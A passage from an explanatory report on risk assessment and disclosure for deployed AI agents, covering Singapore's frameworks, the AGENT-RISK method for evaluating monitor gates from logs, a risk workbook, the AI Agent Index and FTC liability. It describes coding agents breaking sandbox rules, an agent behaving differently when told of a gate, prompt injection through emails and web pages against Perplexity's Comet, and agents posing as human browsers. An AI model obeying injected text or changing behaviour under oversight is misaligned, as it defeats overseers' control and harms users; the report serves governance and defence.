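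Teams also need to decide whether they are scoring a single error or all the errors over a period. Before the retailer added its address check, the refund agent made about five wrong payments a week, at £40 each. If the retailer reads GovTech's dollar amounts as pounds, one wrong payment has an impact of 1 or 2. With a likelihood of 5, the score is either 5 or 10, and the threshold lies between them. A year of such payments costs £10,400, which has an impact of 3 and gives a score of 15. The register should state the period and the number of cases behind each score. The retailer should also record actual figures like these, where it has them, beside the score.

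### Risks that come from the setting

A list organised by capability can miss dangers specific to a workplace or group of customers. The refund agent's ability to make payments would lead the retailer to consider unauthorised transactions, but not necessarily theft through the shop's gift cards. ARC's nine kinds of harm also omit job losses, so a team that followed the list closely could overlook them, as the IBM developers did.

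GovTech Singapore says that detailed assessments of every deployment, configuration change and new capability would take too much work. It describes its framework as "not comprehensive" and presents it as a foundation that organisations can apply to many systems. It expects them to adapt the list of capabilities. For example, a hospital might separate messages to patients from support for clinical decisions. Developers should ask what the worst outcome would be if a capability failed or someone misused it.

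This is a reasonable defence of ARC as a starting point, but adapting it depends on people who know the setting. A deployer should involve its own staff in listing the risks before it scores them, because any risk left off the list won't be scored.

Another gap is interactions between capabilities, which Khoo and colleagues acknowledge cause some residual risks. An agent that reads emails from strangers is fairly harmless if it can only summarise them, and one that pays refunds is safer if an employee enters each request. But an agent that both reads strangers' emails and pays refunds can turn an instruction hidden in an email into a payment. A team that scores one capability at a time needs an extra step to find these cases, such as tracing a malicious email through the system to see what it could trigger.

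### Evidence that the method works

There is little published evidence, and it comes from the people who built ARC. *ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025) describes a tool that automates much of the assessment. A user describes an agent or provides its code, and language models suggest the agent's capabilities and draft a score and explanation for each risk. The user is supposed to review every step before exporting a report.

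Foo and colleagues ran a small pilot of the tool with governance and engineering staff from their own organisation, on real systems the organisation was considering using. On average, participants rated the tool 4.8 out of 5 for usability and 4.4 for accuracy. All of them said it took less than half the time of a manual assessment. Foo and colleagues did not report how many people took part.

These are opinions collected after the task. Nobody compared the results with an independent assessment or checked whether the assessed agents later caused fewer problems. One participant reported that the tool had missed a capability of his system. When a capability is missed, the assessment also leaves out every risk attached to it. For example, a team that overlooked the Fact Checker's web access would miss two of the three highest-scoring risks. Foo and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and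 plan larger studies.

ARC's influence on other work is better documented. Singapore's national framework draws on ARC to describe an agent's parts and refers readers to it for a fuller list of controls. GovTech Singapore's *What is Responsible AI* (2025) reports that GovTech is also testing agents for policy research and cybersecurity, but gives no results from applying ARC to them.

### The national framework

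The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is Singapore's national framework for agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, first published it in January 2026. The current version, 1.5, dates from 20 May, with a further update on 5 June. The framework is for organisations that build their own agents or buy them from others. Its four parts cover limiting risks in advance, keeping people accountable, using technical measures, and helping users act responsibly.

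**Limiting risks in advance.** Organisations should first decide whether a task suits an agent, since ordinary software with fixed steps may do it better. IMDA lists risk factors but does not score them. For example, access to sensitive data and irreversible actions increase the impact of a failure, while greater autonomy and contact with outside systems increase its likelihood. An organisation should then give the agent only the tools and data it needs. IMDA prefers limits in the software, such as the refund agent's £100 cap, to instructions in a prompt. Each agent should also have its own identity, linked to a responsible person or department.

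One of IMDA's case studies shows a way to grade risk without multiplication. Dayos, a software company, introduced an agent to handle its internal IT requests. For each type of request, the company considered how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | Resolve the request with the user; a reviewer later audits a sample |
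| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes | Nothing |

Dayos did not have to estimate how often the agent would be wrong, which is hard to know before launch. Staff can also see directly from the grades what the agent may do. However, the account comes from the company and includes no error rates.

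**Keeping people accountable.** IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. If no supervisor is available, the system should refuse the action by default. Organisations should also track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long each review takes, because few rejections and quick decisions can signal rubber-stamping. Reviewers will also reject very little if the agent is nearly always right, so these figures cannot replace testing whether reviewers catch known errors.

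An organisation that buys an agent should settle responsibilities for security, performance and data protection in the contract. If the supplier won't disclose enough about the agent, the buyer should restrict its use or look for an alternative.

**Technical measures.** Organisations should test whole tasks repeatedly, including which tools the agent chooses and whether it follows company rules. In a trial by Google and Singapore government agencies, an agent helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it included personal details that the application did not need. Records of its reasoning showed that it sometimes treated the details as relevant or assumed it had to use everything it had received. Realistic testing revealed this specific problem, which a general list of risks might include only as "data leak".

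IMDA also recommends a gradual launch, continuous monitoring and logs that nobody can delete. GovTech followed this approach with AI coding assistants. It began in October 2025 with its own employees, on low-risk systems. It also blocked the assistants from connecting to external tools through MCP, a common standard for such connections. GovTech is now extending access to developers in other government agencies, with outside contractors to follow.

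**Helping users act responsibly.** IMDA distinguishes people who interact with an organisation's agent, such as customers, from employees who use agents in their work.

| Audience | What the organisation should provide |
|---|---|
| Customers and others who deal with the agent | A notice at the point of contact that they are dealing with an agent; what it can do and decide; how it uses their data; what they are responsible for checking; a human contact for problems |
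| Employees who work with the agent | All of the above, plus training in suitable uses, clear instructions, common failures and oversight; enough practice to keep their core skills |

Workday, a human resources software company, for example, gives users factsheets on what its agents can and cannot do. Its recruiting agent can compare candidates with a job's requirements but cannot make hiring decisions. For the refund inbox, the retailer could begin each reply with "An AI agent wrote this message and can approve refunds of up to £100", followed by the address of a person who can review the decision.

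Some of the advice gives users too much responsibility. IMDA suggests asking them to double-check all the information an agent provides, but a customer cannot check a refusal without knowing the reason for it. For employees, IMDA recommends refresher courses and a way to report errors, but not tests of whether they understood their training.

### What the May revision changed

IMDA revised the framework after feedback from more than 60 companies. Most of the changes add detail to the existing guidance.

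| Subject | Main additions in version 1.5 |
|---|---|
| Risks | Problems that arise between agents, such as conflicting goals; complex systems and third-party agents as risk factors |
| Accountability | Separate roles for companies that provide platforms and companies that build applications; monitoring of reviewers' rejections and response times |
| Technical measures | Advice on choosing between fixed software limits and prompt instructions; reviews when an agent changes |
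| Users | More on the loss of skills, and on how work would continue if an agent failed |

Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) also points to the new case studies, which show how organisations have put the advice into practice. These examples make the framework easier to apply, but the organisations had an interest in presenting their systems well.

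### What is binding

The national framework is guidance. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information described it that way at its launch (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and the May revision did not make it law. ARC is also voluntary, so its "cardinal" controls are mandatory only within an organisation that has chosen to apply them.

Other laws apply to agents whether or not a company uses either framework. In GovTech Singapore's example, an agent exposes patients' health records. This could breach Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act and lead to criminal liability under the Healthcare Services Act, and the organisation would have to notify the data protection authority within three days. A low risk score does not remove such duties. The Fact Checker's team gave leaks from its database the lowest possible score because the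 database typically held public information. A team whose database holds personal data should keep the risk of leaks in its register, whatever the score.

It is less clear who would pay for the harm. IMDA states that organisations remain accountable for the agents they deploy, but the Singapore law firm Rajah & Tann Asia considers the division of legal liability for autonomous agents' actions an open question. If the refund agent paid a thief because of a weakness in the underlying model, the framework would not determine how the retailer, the developer and the model provider should share the loss. The retailer would need to negotiate each party's share in its contracts before the agent goes live.

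## Reassessing an agent when it changes

A risk assessment can go out of date when an agent's model, tools, permissions or instructions change. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists the prompt, model and tools among the things that stay fixed during a test run. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), developers told an agent not to output links or text unrelated to the user's topic. The agent's measured risk fell by about half, on average, across a few attacks that tried to force such output. A later edit to the instructions could remove that protection.

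The deployer's statements about the agent also go out of date. Suppose the retailer announces that its agent approves refunds of up to £100, and later lets the agent edit delivery addresses. The announcement is still true, but a customer whose parcel goes missing has no reason to suspect that the agent changed the address.

Testing every change to an agent on real customers would expose them to the risk being assessed. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines how much a deployer can learn about a proposed change from the logs it already has. Those logs are nearly enough to assess some changes, but may be almost useless for assessing a new model.

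### What counts as a change

The main example is a coding agent with a monitor, a second AI model that scores each proposed action for risk. Based on the score, a gate runs the action, stops the whole task, or refuses the action and lets the agent try again. A change replaces one or more parts of this system, such as the gate or the agent's own model. The deployer has to declare which parts it will replace, when, and what information the new parts will use.

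Zhao and colleagues build on a definition from 1981 by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who described risk as a set of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence. They add the available records and the permitted changes:

ℜ = (E, ℓ, K, C)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the refund inbox |
|---|---|---|
| ℜ | The full risk specification | All the entries below |
| E | Execution: the parts that run and how they affect one another | The agent, the monitor, the gate and the payment system |
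| ℓ | Loss: what counts as failure, harm or cost | A payment on the wrong order counts as harm |
| K | Records: what the log keeps | Each action, risk score and payment |
| C | The changes under consideration | A new gate, model or tool |

The risk of a change is then, in simplified notation:

q = ρ(X after the change, given r)

Here X is the outcome of interest, such as whether harm occurs, and r is what the log contained when the change took effect. The function ρ summarises X as a single number, usually a probability or an average. Because logs are incomplete, several values of q may fit the same log. Zhao and colleagues call these values the identified set. If the set runs from 1% to 40%, the deployer can claim only that q lies in that range.

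The method assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent does not react to the change in advance. The first assumption would fail if a provider updated a model without changing its name, and the deployer might not notice.

### What a log can settle

The deployer replays each logged episode, meaning one recorded run of the agent, under the new rule until the old and new rules first disagree. There are three possibilities. The rules may agree throughout, the new rule may stop the episode, or the episode may continue in a way that the log never recorded. The probability of harm after the change is the sum of the three:

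P₁(harm) = P₀(harm and agree) + E₀[b(h) × 1{stop}] + P₁(harm and continue)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P₀, P₁ | Probabilities under the current system and the changed one |
| E₀ | The average over episodes of the current system |
| h | What happened in an episode up to and including the stop |
| b(h) | The probability of harm that the deployer assigns to an episode stopped after h, including harm already done |
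| 1{stop} | 1 if the new rule stops the episode, otherwise 0 |

The deployer can read the "agree" term from the log but has to declare b(h) itself, because the logged system never stopped anything and the log therefore has no record of what follows a stop. The "continue" term needs similar logged cases or new runs. Without either, the deployer can only calculate a best and a worst case.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that a log determines the first two terms only if any two episodes that look identical in the log contribute the same amount to the sum. A log that records whether harm occurred, but not when, does not meet this condition, because a stop prevents only later harm. Logging more episodes does not help. In one test with 300 episodes, a log that included the timing of harm supported a claim that at most 6.4% of episodes would be harmful. Without the timing, the lowest limit the log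 could support was 15.9%.

### An illustration with the refund agent

The figures here are invented. The retailer has logs of 10,000 emails, ten of which led to a wrong payment, and considers a gate that intervenes when a payment gets a high risk score. Replaying the logs gives this result:

| Under the new gate | Emails | Wrong payments in the log |
|---|---|---|
| The gate never intervenes | 9,600 | 4 |
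| The gate intervenes after a wrong payment | 1 | 1 |
| The gate intervenes before any wrong payment | 399 | 5 |

Suppose the gate stops the agent and passes the email to an employee. If employees make no mistakes, five wrong payments remain, or 0.05% of emails, half the current rate. If employees pay wrongly on 1% of the 399 emails, the total rises to about nine, and most of the benefit disappears. The declared stop value therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the log. If the log did not record the time of each payment, the retailer could say only that between four and ten wrong payments would remain.

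Now suppose the gate refuses the payment and lets the agent try again. The log contains no refusals, so the outcomes of all 399 emails are unknown. Between 5 and 404 emails would end in a wrong payment, or 0.05% to 4.04%. The retailer reruns the 399 cases in a copy of its systems and finds three wrong payments, for a total of eight, or 0.08%. But with so few wrong payments, the upper 95% confidence limit is about 0.14%, so the retailer can't yet claim that this gate improves on the current rate of 0.10%.

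### How the method performed in tests

Zhao and colleagues logged about 49,000 episodes, mostly of coding agents in a closed test environment. They counted breaking a rule, such as a ban on network access, as harm. In the main test, they logged 7,200 episodes without intervention and then considered two gates that refuse actions and let the agent retry. They would approve a gate only if they had 95% confidence that the harm rate was at most 25% and the task success rate was at least 37%.

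| | Looser gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Episodes rerun from saved states | 1,032 | 2,929 |
| Harm predicted after the reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Reject | Approve |

The log alone was not enough to decide either case, but the reruns led to the same decisions as the live runs. Not counting the original log, they needed about half the agent calls of a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably. Treating each refusal as a stop would have led to the looser gate being wrongly approved. In all four tests of this type, however, live harm was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher than predicted, so a deployer close to its limit should leave a margin.

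Reruns also require preparation. The team had saved 16,456 states of the sandbox, which took up 441 GB, and later calculated that 6,332 would have been enough to estimate harm. A retailer's saved states would contain customer data and need protection. If a restored copy differs too much from the live system, reruns can't justify approval, however many there are.

A new model was much harder to assess because it reproduced none of 99 logged episodes, so the old log could not be used to estimate its harm. Changes to teams of agents can mislead testers too. A second agent broke the rules in 11.5% of runs when it took over a first agent's unfinished work, but in 17.8% when it started the same tasks from scratch. Both agents broke the rules in 8.5% of the handovers, over four times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

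These results come from two simulated settings and one family of open-weight models. The agents were not trying to evade oversight, and nobody tested whether the declared stop values accurately reflected harm.

### The review of sources and incidents

Zhao and colleagues organise the method around six characteristics of agents: approval gates, partial records, long tasks, model releases, state shared between agents, and cues that tell an agent about oversight. They selected these after reviewing 85 papers and reports. Two language models coded 23 of these sources and 30 incidents from the AI Incident Database for 20 candidate characteristics. The incidents were reported in 2025 and 2026 and involved agents that use tools.

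Zhao and colleagues selected only characteristics that came up often, persisted despite current safeguards, and had a formal result within the framework. They acknowledge that the last condition is partly circular. The review therefore shows that the six characteristics are real concerns, but not that they matter most. For example, they don't include prompt injection or reviewers' workload.

### The Probabilistic Risk Assessment workbook

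Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the likelihood and severity of accidents in nuclear plants and spacecraft by tracing the events that lead to them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to general-purpose AI through a spreadsheet workbook. The assessment starts from scenarios, so it can include harms that do not appear in any log.

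Assessors go through the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to the outside world and the areas of life it could affect. For each, they ask what harm would be possible if that one feature reached its highest plausible level. They consider harm from competence, such as a well-executed cyberattack, as well as from mistakes. They then break each scenario into steps, for example:

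P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

The assessors place the result in a severity band and a likelihood band. Severity runs from 1 (at least one death or $10 million in damage) to 6 (at least 500 million deaths or $400 trillion in damage). Likelihood runs from 0 (practically impossible) to 8 (at least 1 in 10), and most bands cover a factor of ten. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. For example, severity 3 with likelihood 5 gives level 4.

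The final report card shows the highest risk level for each group of system features, the highest level overall, and a profile across six kinds of societal damage, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. A separate log contains the scenarios, evidence and assumptions. If assessors disagree, they compare their reasons and then use the highest remaining estimate.

The workbook was an early version in initial user testing when the paper appeared, and its likelihood table needs correction. Odds of one in a billion fall in a gap between the two lowest bands. The table also gives rolling a double six three times in a row as an example of odds between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, but the odds are 1 in 46,656. An assessor who relied on that example would be off by two bands.

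### What a board, customer or regulator could use

| Reader | Result for a specific change (AGENT-RISK) | Report card (workbook) |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Can approve or reject the change against limits it set earlier | Can see which broad risks need investigation |
| Customer | Learns little about what the agent may now do | Learns little about everyday errors |
| Regulator | Can check the estimate against logs and reruns | Can question the scenarios and assumptions behind the levels |

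A board deciding on a change needs the AGENT-RISK result more than the report card's overall figure. That figure is a maximum, so adding ten new risks at level 4 doesn't change it for a system already at level 5. The levels are also ordinal, like the scores in Singapore's method. The workbook's scale suits a model provider better than a retailer, and it is too coarse for the refund agent because £10,400 of wrong payments a year is far below its lowest severity band.

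Regulators should ask for the records behind either result. Customers need a plain sentence about what has changed and whom to contact.

### Too little data on rare, severe harms

An obvious objection to both methods is that the worst harms are too rare to estimate. Zhao and colleagues' own formula shows how serious this is. To show that a harm rate is below a limit, a live test needs on average at least this many independent episodes:

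n = kl(1 − β, α) / kl(q, q\*)

Here q is the true harm rate and q\* is the limit. The tester accepts a probability α of approving an unsafe change and β of failing to approve a safe one. The function kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how easily data can distinguish the rates a and b.

With α at 5% and β at 10%, showing that a true rate of 1 in 2,000 is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 15,500 episodes. Showing that a true rate of 1 in 2 million is below 1 in a million takes about 15.5 million episodes, which the retailer would need almost 300 years to collect at 1,000 emails a week.

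Zhao and colleagues tested harms that occurred in roughly 3% to 50% of episodes, so their experiments do not answer the objection. Their method can usefully return a wide range instead of a false number. But reruns start from logged episodes, so they will not reveal an attack that has never happened. The formula also assumes independence, which fails if one malicious email triggers hundreds of refunds.

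Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands to avoid false precision, and they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to a precise answer about a less important risk. They argue that, for catastrophes, the size of the harm and a reasoned case that it could happen matter more than an exact probability. They concede that such estimates are subjective, hard to validate and not perfectly reproducible.

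Breaking a scenario into steps does not give assessors more data on how likely each step is. If they underestimate the probability of each of three steps by a factor of ten, their estimate for the whole scenario is a thousand times too low. At the highest severity, such an error might lower the likelihood from 6 to 3 but the risk level only from 8 to 7, because severity largely determines the level. The risk level is good enough to justify a precaution, such as a cap on total daily refunds, but not a claim to have measured the risk.

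### Which changes call for fresh notice

Several sources list events that should trigger a new assessment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* names new integrations, a different deployment model and changes in data access. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest major model updates, newly discovered exploits and scheduled reviews, with a named person responsible for starting each reassessment. *Recursive Governance* (2026) treats an edit to an agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) as a model change that needs validation. It recommends keeping a register of approved prompts and automatically suspending any agent whose prompt does not match the register.

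These are rules for reassessment, not for notice. Apart from any legal duty, such as those the EU AI Act attaches to substantial modifications, a sensible extension is to notify people when a change makes earlier information wrong or alters what they should do. For the retailer, that could mean the following:

| Change | Source of the reassessment trigger | Suggested notice |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can edit delivery addresses | *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* | Tell customers and support staff before launch |
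| The agent can read more customer data | *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* | Tell the customers concerned before access begins |
| The provider replaces the model | Wisakanto and colleagues | Tell staff which errors to watch for; tell customers if the service changes |
| Someone edits the prompt | *Recursive Governance* | Tell staff if claims will be treated differently; only record a corrected typo |
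| Researchers discover a new exploit | Wisakanto and colleagues | Tell staff at once, and customers if they need to act |

The retailer should be careful when telling the agent about a change. When Zhao and colleagues mentioned a new gate in their agent's prompt, the gate stopped 181 of 400 episodes, compared with 153 when the prompt did not mention it. Harm stayed the same, at ten episodes, but the log no longer predicted how often the gate would stop the agent. If the retailer adds a rule to the agent's instructions, it should test the agent with that text before telling staff how many extra claims to expect.

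## What the makers of 30 agents tell the public

A company that wants to assess an agent before buying it has to start with what the developer has published. To measure how much developers publish, Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, from the price to the results of safety tests. They found most of this information, but more than half of the safety entries were empty.

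### How the researchers filled in the index

The 2025 AI Agent Index covers 30 agents, fewer than the 67 in an earlier edition, but studies them in more depth. Staufer and colleagues used language models to find 95 candidates, then kept agents that could choose their own tools, change things in their surroundings and handle varied tasks with limited supervision. Each product also had to be open to the public, usable without programming skills, and either popular or made by a prominent company. These rules exclude narrow agents such as the refund inbox, but 13 of the 30 are enterprise platforms on which a retailer could build one.

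Seven of the researchers filled in the fields from documentation, websites, demonstrations and what they could see in the products. They did not test how any agent behaved. A second researcher reviewed every entry, and the team settled disagreements over 37 of the 1,350 fields. The index describes the agents as of 31 December 2025.

On 12 December 2025, the team sent each company its draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January. Only 23% of the companies had replied at all by publication, and the team received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents. The request was easy to ignore over the Christmas holidays, so most entries rest on the researchers' own searches.

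### What an empty field means

Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they could find no public information, and "None" only where they had confirmed that something was absent. "None found" is evidence about disclosure and doesn't show that an agent has no safeguards. Perplexity, for example, may have tested its Comet browser thoroughly and published nothing about it. But a buyer can't rely on a safeguard without some evidence that it exists.

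Companies can have good reasons to keep details private, since a full description of a filter may help an attacker get past it. That does not explain why a developer would not disclose whether an outside firm tested the agent.

The researchers also counted only information about the agent itself. If a business platform runs on one of OpenAI's models, OpenAI's safety tests of that model do not count as information about the platform. This makes the totals look worse than they would if every relevant document counted. The rule is sound, though, because a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still follow an instruction hidden in an email once a developer connects it to an inbox.

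Filled fields, which average 14 words, can also mislead. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the best documented of the 30 agents and the only one with information in all eight safety fields, but that does not make it the safest. Two of the fields contain the same sentence, which refers readers to a section on misuse in the system card of an Anthropic model. A third records that attackers used the product in a cyber espionage campaign.

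### Where the safety information runs out

Of the 240 safety fields (eight for each agent), 135 (56%) had no public information, compared with 92 of the 1,110 other fields in the index (about 8%).

| Safety field | What the researchers found for the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Guardrails against harmful actions | Nothing documented for 9 |
| Containment, such as a sealed-off virtual computer | Documented for 9 |
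| Kinds of risk evaluated | System cards on catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse for 7 |
| Results of internal safety tests | Nothing disclosed for 25 |
| Testing by third parties | No information for 23 |
| Capability benchmarks | Results reported for 9 |
| Rewards or a reporting channel for people who find security flaws | Available for 18 |
| Known incidents or security concerns | Found for 8 |

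Developers refer to a company safety framework for half of the 30 agents but publish internal safety results for only five. Staufer and colleagues call this a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which a company publishes general commitments but is selective about the evidence it shares.

The paper also contrasts the makers' silence on safety with their publicity for capabilities. The difference in public test results is fairly small, since nine agents had capability benchmarks and five had safety results. At least 16 of the 30 had neither, so many buyers can't check from public test results whether an agent works well or is safe.

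The last row of the table is easy to misread because researchers find flaws mainly in the products they study. An agent with no known incidents may be safe, or it may have attracted less attention.

### Telling other people that an AI is acting

Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents have no documented default for telling users or third parties that they are dealing with an AI. Enterprise platforms generally leave this disclosure to the business that deploys the agent. A retailer that builds its refund agent on such a platform therefore has to add its own notice and check that the notice appears in every message.

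Websites can also have trouble identifying the agents that visit them. A program normally identifies itself to a website with a short text called a user-agent string. Seven of the 30 agents have stable, published strings and network addresses that a site can check. Six others use strings like those of the Chrome browser and connect from home or local addresses, so their visits look like a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent adds a cryptographic signature to each request, which lets the site confirm where the request came from.

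This also affects the retailer, because its customers may send agents to its shop. If a customer says she never ordered a coat, the retailer would want to know whether her agent did, and that is much harder to prove without a signature.

### What an agent's system card covers

A system card for an AI model describes the model's abilities, tests and risks. An agent-specific card should cover the model and its tools, memory and permissions, since much of an agent's dangerous behaviour comes from that combination. Staufer and colleagues list four systems as having an agent-specific card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

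Four is a generous count, because elsewhere in the same paper the researchers name only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated card. Claude Code's entry relies on the card for the Opus 4.5 model. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is not listed under that name among the 30 products on the AI Agent Index website. According to the website, developers disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy.

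ChatGPT Agent can browse websites and act on them for a user. OpenAI's tests of it covered seven subjects, most of which would also apply to a chatbot. The table lists these subjects beside what a retailer would still have to find out for itself.

| OpenAI tested | This helps a reader judge | A retailer would still have to test |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with usage policies; jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat safety training) | Whether users can talk the agent into forbidden tasks | Whether the agent keeps to the retailer's own refund rules |
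| Hallucinations | How often the agent states falsehoods in a benchmark | How often a falsehood leads to a wrong payment |
| Fairness | Whether the agent treats groups of people differently | Whether it refuses some groups of customers more often |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyber capabilities | Whether the agent could help with a serious attack | What a thief could do with the permissions the retailer grants |
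| Autonomy | How much the agent can do without help | Whether it stays within its limits over a whole refund |

OpenAI can't test each retailer's setup in advance, so the right-hand column isn't a criticism of the company. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure buyers and regulators. An agent's card could also falsely reassure a buyer who treats its general results as results for their own business.

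Ordinary users of ChatGPT Agent may not foresee which request will set off an action with real consequences, because the same chat window handles simple questions at L1 and actions on the web at L4. A long technical document is a poor way to warn them, so the warning has to appear in the product when a request is about to set off such an action.

### Gaps by type of agent

Enterprise agents had the largest share of empty safety fields and chat agents the smallest.

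| Type | Agents | Empty safety fields | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 | 44% |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 | 66% |

The amount disclosed about an agent may depend more on who makes it than on the type of product. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI make seven of the 12 chat agents but only two of the 13 enterprise agents, and the large AI companies report most about safety in general. The chat agents also include both extremes, with all eight fields filled for Claude Code and one each for Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi.

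The browser figure is based on only five products, and it is unclear which agents belong in the category. The paper discusses Browser Use, which is advertised as browsing "like a human", with the browser agents, but the website lists it as an enterprise agent.

Chinese developers published less about their governance than others did. Of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, only one had a published safety framework, and only one had documented compliance with a recognised standard. Two native Chinese speakers checked the Mandarin sources, but Staufer and colleagues caution that the companies may comply with standards without saying so publicly.

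Enterprise platforms have the least public safety information, yet businesses connect them to customer records and leave them running on automatic triggers, often at L3 to L5. Their makers may give paying clients more information in private. A retailer should ask for it before signing, while it still has some bargaining power.

### ChatGPT Agent, Comet and Breeze

Staufer and colleagues describe one product of each type in detail.

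| | ChatGPT Agent (chat) | Perplexity Comet (browser) | HubSpot Breeze (enterprise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | L2 to L4 | L4 to L5 | L1 to L3 during design; L5 when events trigger it |
| Agent-specific safety tests | Published in a system card | None found | A penetration test, without published methods or results |
| Containment | A virtual computer with limited network access | None found beyond defences against prompt injection | Works mainly with internal databases and tools |
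| Who sets the limits | Mostly OpenAI | Mostly Perplexity | Largely the business that configures the agent |

Unlike most of the other makers, OpenAI controls both the model and the product built on it, so it can test them together and require the user's approval for sensitive steps such as a checkout.

Comet is the most autonomous of the three and has the least published evidence. Once a user gives it a task, it continues without asking. In 2025, security researchers showed that text on a malicious web page could act as a command to Comet, and that a crafted link could extract data from services connected to it. Perplexity has published useful research on defending browser agents against such attacks, but the research does not show how often attacks on Comet itself still succeed.

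Perplexity has also had to defend how Comet deals with websites. Many sites use a robots.txt file to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works "just like a human assistant" and need not follow those instructions. The argument has some merit when the agent only reads a page its user could have opened, but it is weaker when the agent buys something, because the shop then has a customer it can't recognise and whose terms it never agreed to. Amazon threatened legal action over Comet's failure to identify itself as an agent, and filed a complaint in a US federal court in 2025.

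The public record on Breeze is also thin, in this case because customers configure much of the agent themselves. HubSpot requires approval of actions by default, but a business can let agents run in the background without it. The researchers also found no documented way to stop a Breeze agent once it is running, and the same is true of three other products. HubSpot may well have a stop control, but a buyer should ask about it first, because an employee who sees the agent sending wrong refunds needs to know where it is.

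All three descriptions stop at the end of 2025, so they may be out of date. In June 2026, the AI Agent Index website still showed the 2025 edition. A buyer can use an entry to prepare questions for the supplier but should not quote it as a description of the current product.

### Why a security certificate is not enough

Enterprise developers often answer questions about safety with certificates. Twenty-five of the 30 agents had at least one documented compliance standard. HubSpot's list for Breeze includes SOC 2, GDPR (a law on personal data) and HIPAA (a law on health data).

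Security standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 cover how a company protects its systems and data. An examiner might check who can open the customer database, whether the company encrypts it and how staff respond to a break-in. These controls can all work and the refund agent can still pay the wrong customer. The agent has permission to read the order and send the money, so nothing unusual has happened from a security point of view.

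A penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system, has a similar limit. The testers may confirm that outsiders can't get into the platform's servers without checking whether a polite email can get the agent to refund an order twice. The results might cover such attacks if the testers were asked to try them, but HubSpot's account omits the methods, so readers can't tell.

The retailer still needs the certificate, because a leak of customer records would be serious. It needs other evidence about the agent's behaviour, such as the share of test refunds that went to the wrong person, the email attacks that testers tried, and the date and version of the agent they tested.

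### When a public claim turns out to be false

In the United States, what a company publishes about an agent can later be used against the company. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business conduct and has no exemption for AI products. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) defines deception as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer.

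*FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports FTC chair Andrew Ferguson's view that businesses that use agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Ferguson compared an agent to a tool that does what someone tells it to do. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson also objected to language that treats agents like people, which he sees as an attempt to shield companies from liability.

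The comparison works well for a retailer whose agent wrongly refuses refunds under rules the retailer wrote. It works less well when the agent does something nobody at these companies asked for, such as paying a thief who tricked it by email. Ferguson's remarks rule out blaming the agent but, like Singapore's national framework, leave open how the companies involved should share the loss.

They were also non-binding remarks at an event. The FTC's main written text on AI claims is its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which was still a proposal at the end of August. It addresses a different problem, companies that secretly steer their systems' answers for ideological reasons, and responds to an executive order from President Trump about state AI laws.

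Its reasoning still applies to agents. In announcing the proposal, the FTC (2026) refers to explicit and implicit representations about how effective AI systems are and which tasks they suit. A developer that sells an agent for handling refunds makes such a representation. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC seeks comment on AI accuracy policy statement* (2026) points out that the proposal also uses AI companies' marketing as evidence of what they promised.

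A company may be able to avoid deceiving people by truthfully disclosing what its system aims to do. But the disclosure has to be clear and conspicuous enough to change what consumers expect. Holland & Knight (2026) note that the FTC would not accept one buried in the terms of service. By the same reasoning, a developer that advertises an agent as safe to run unsupervised could not rely on a line in its terms telling users to check every action.

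Some statements are much easier to hold against a company than others:

| Public statement about an agent | How someone could test it |
|---|---|
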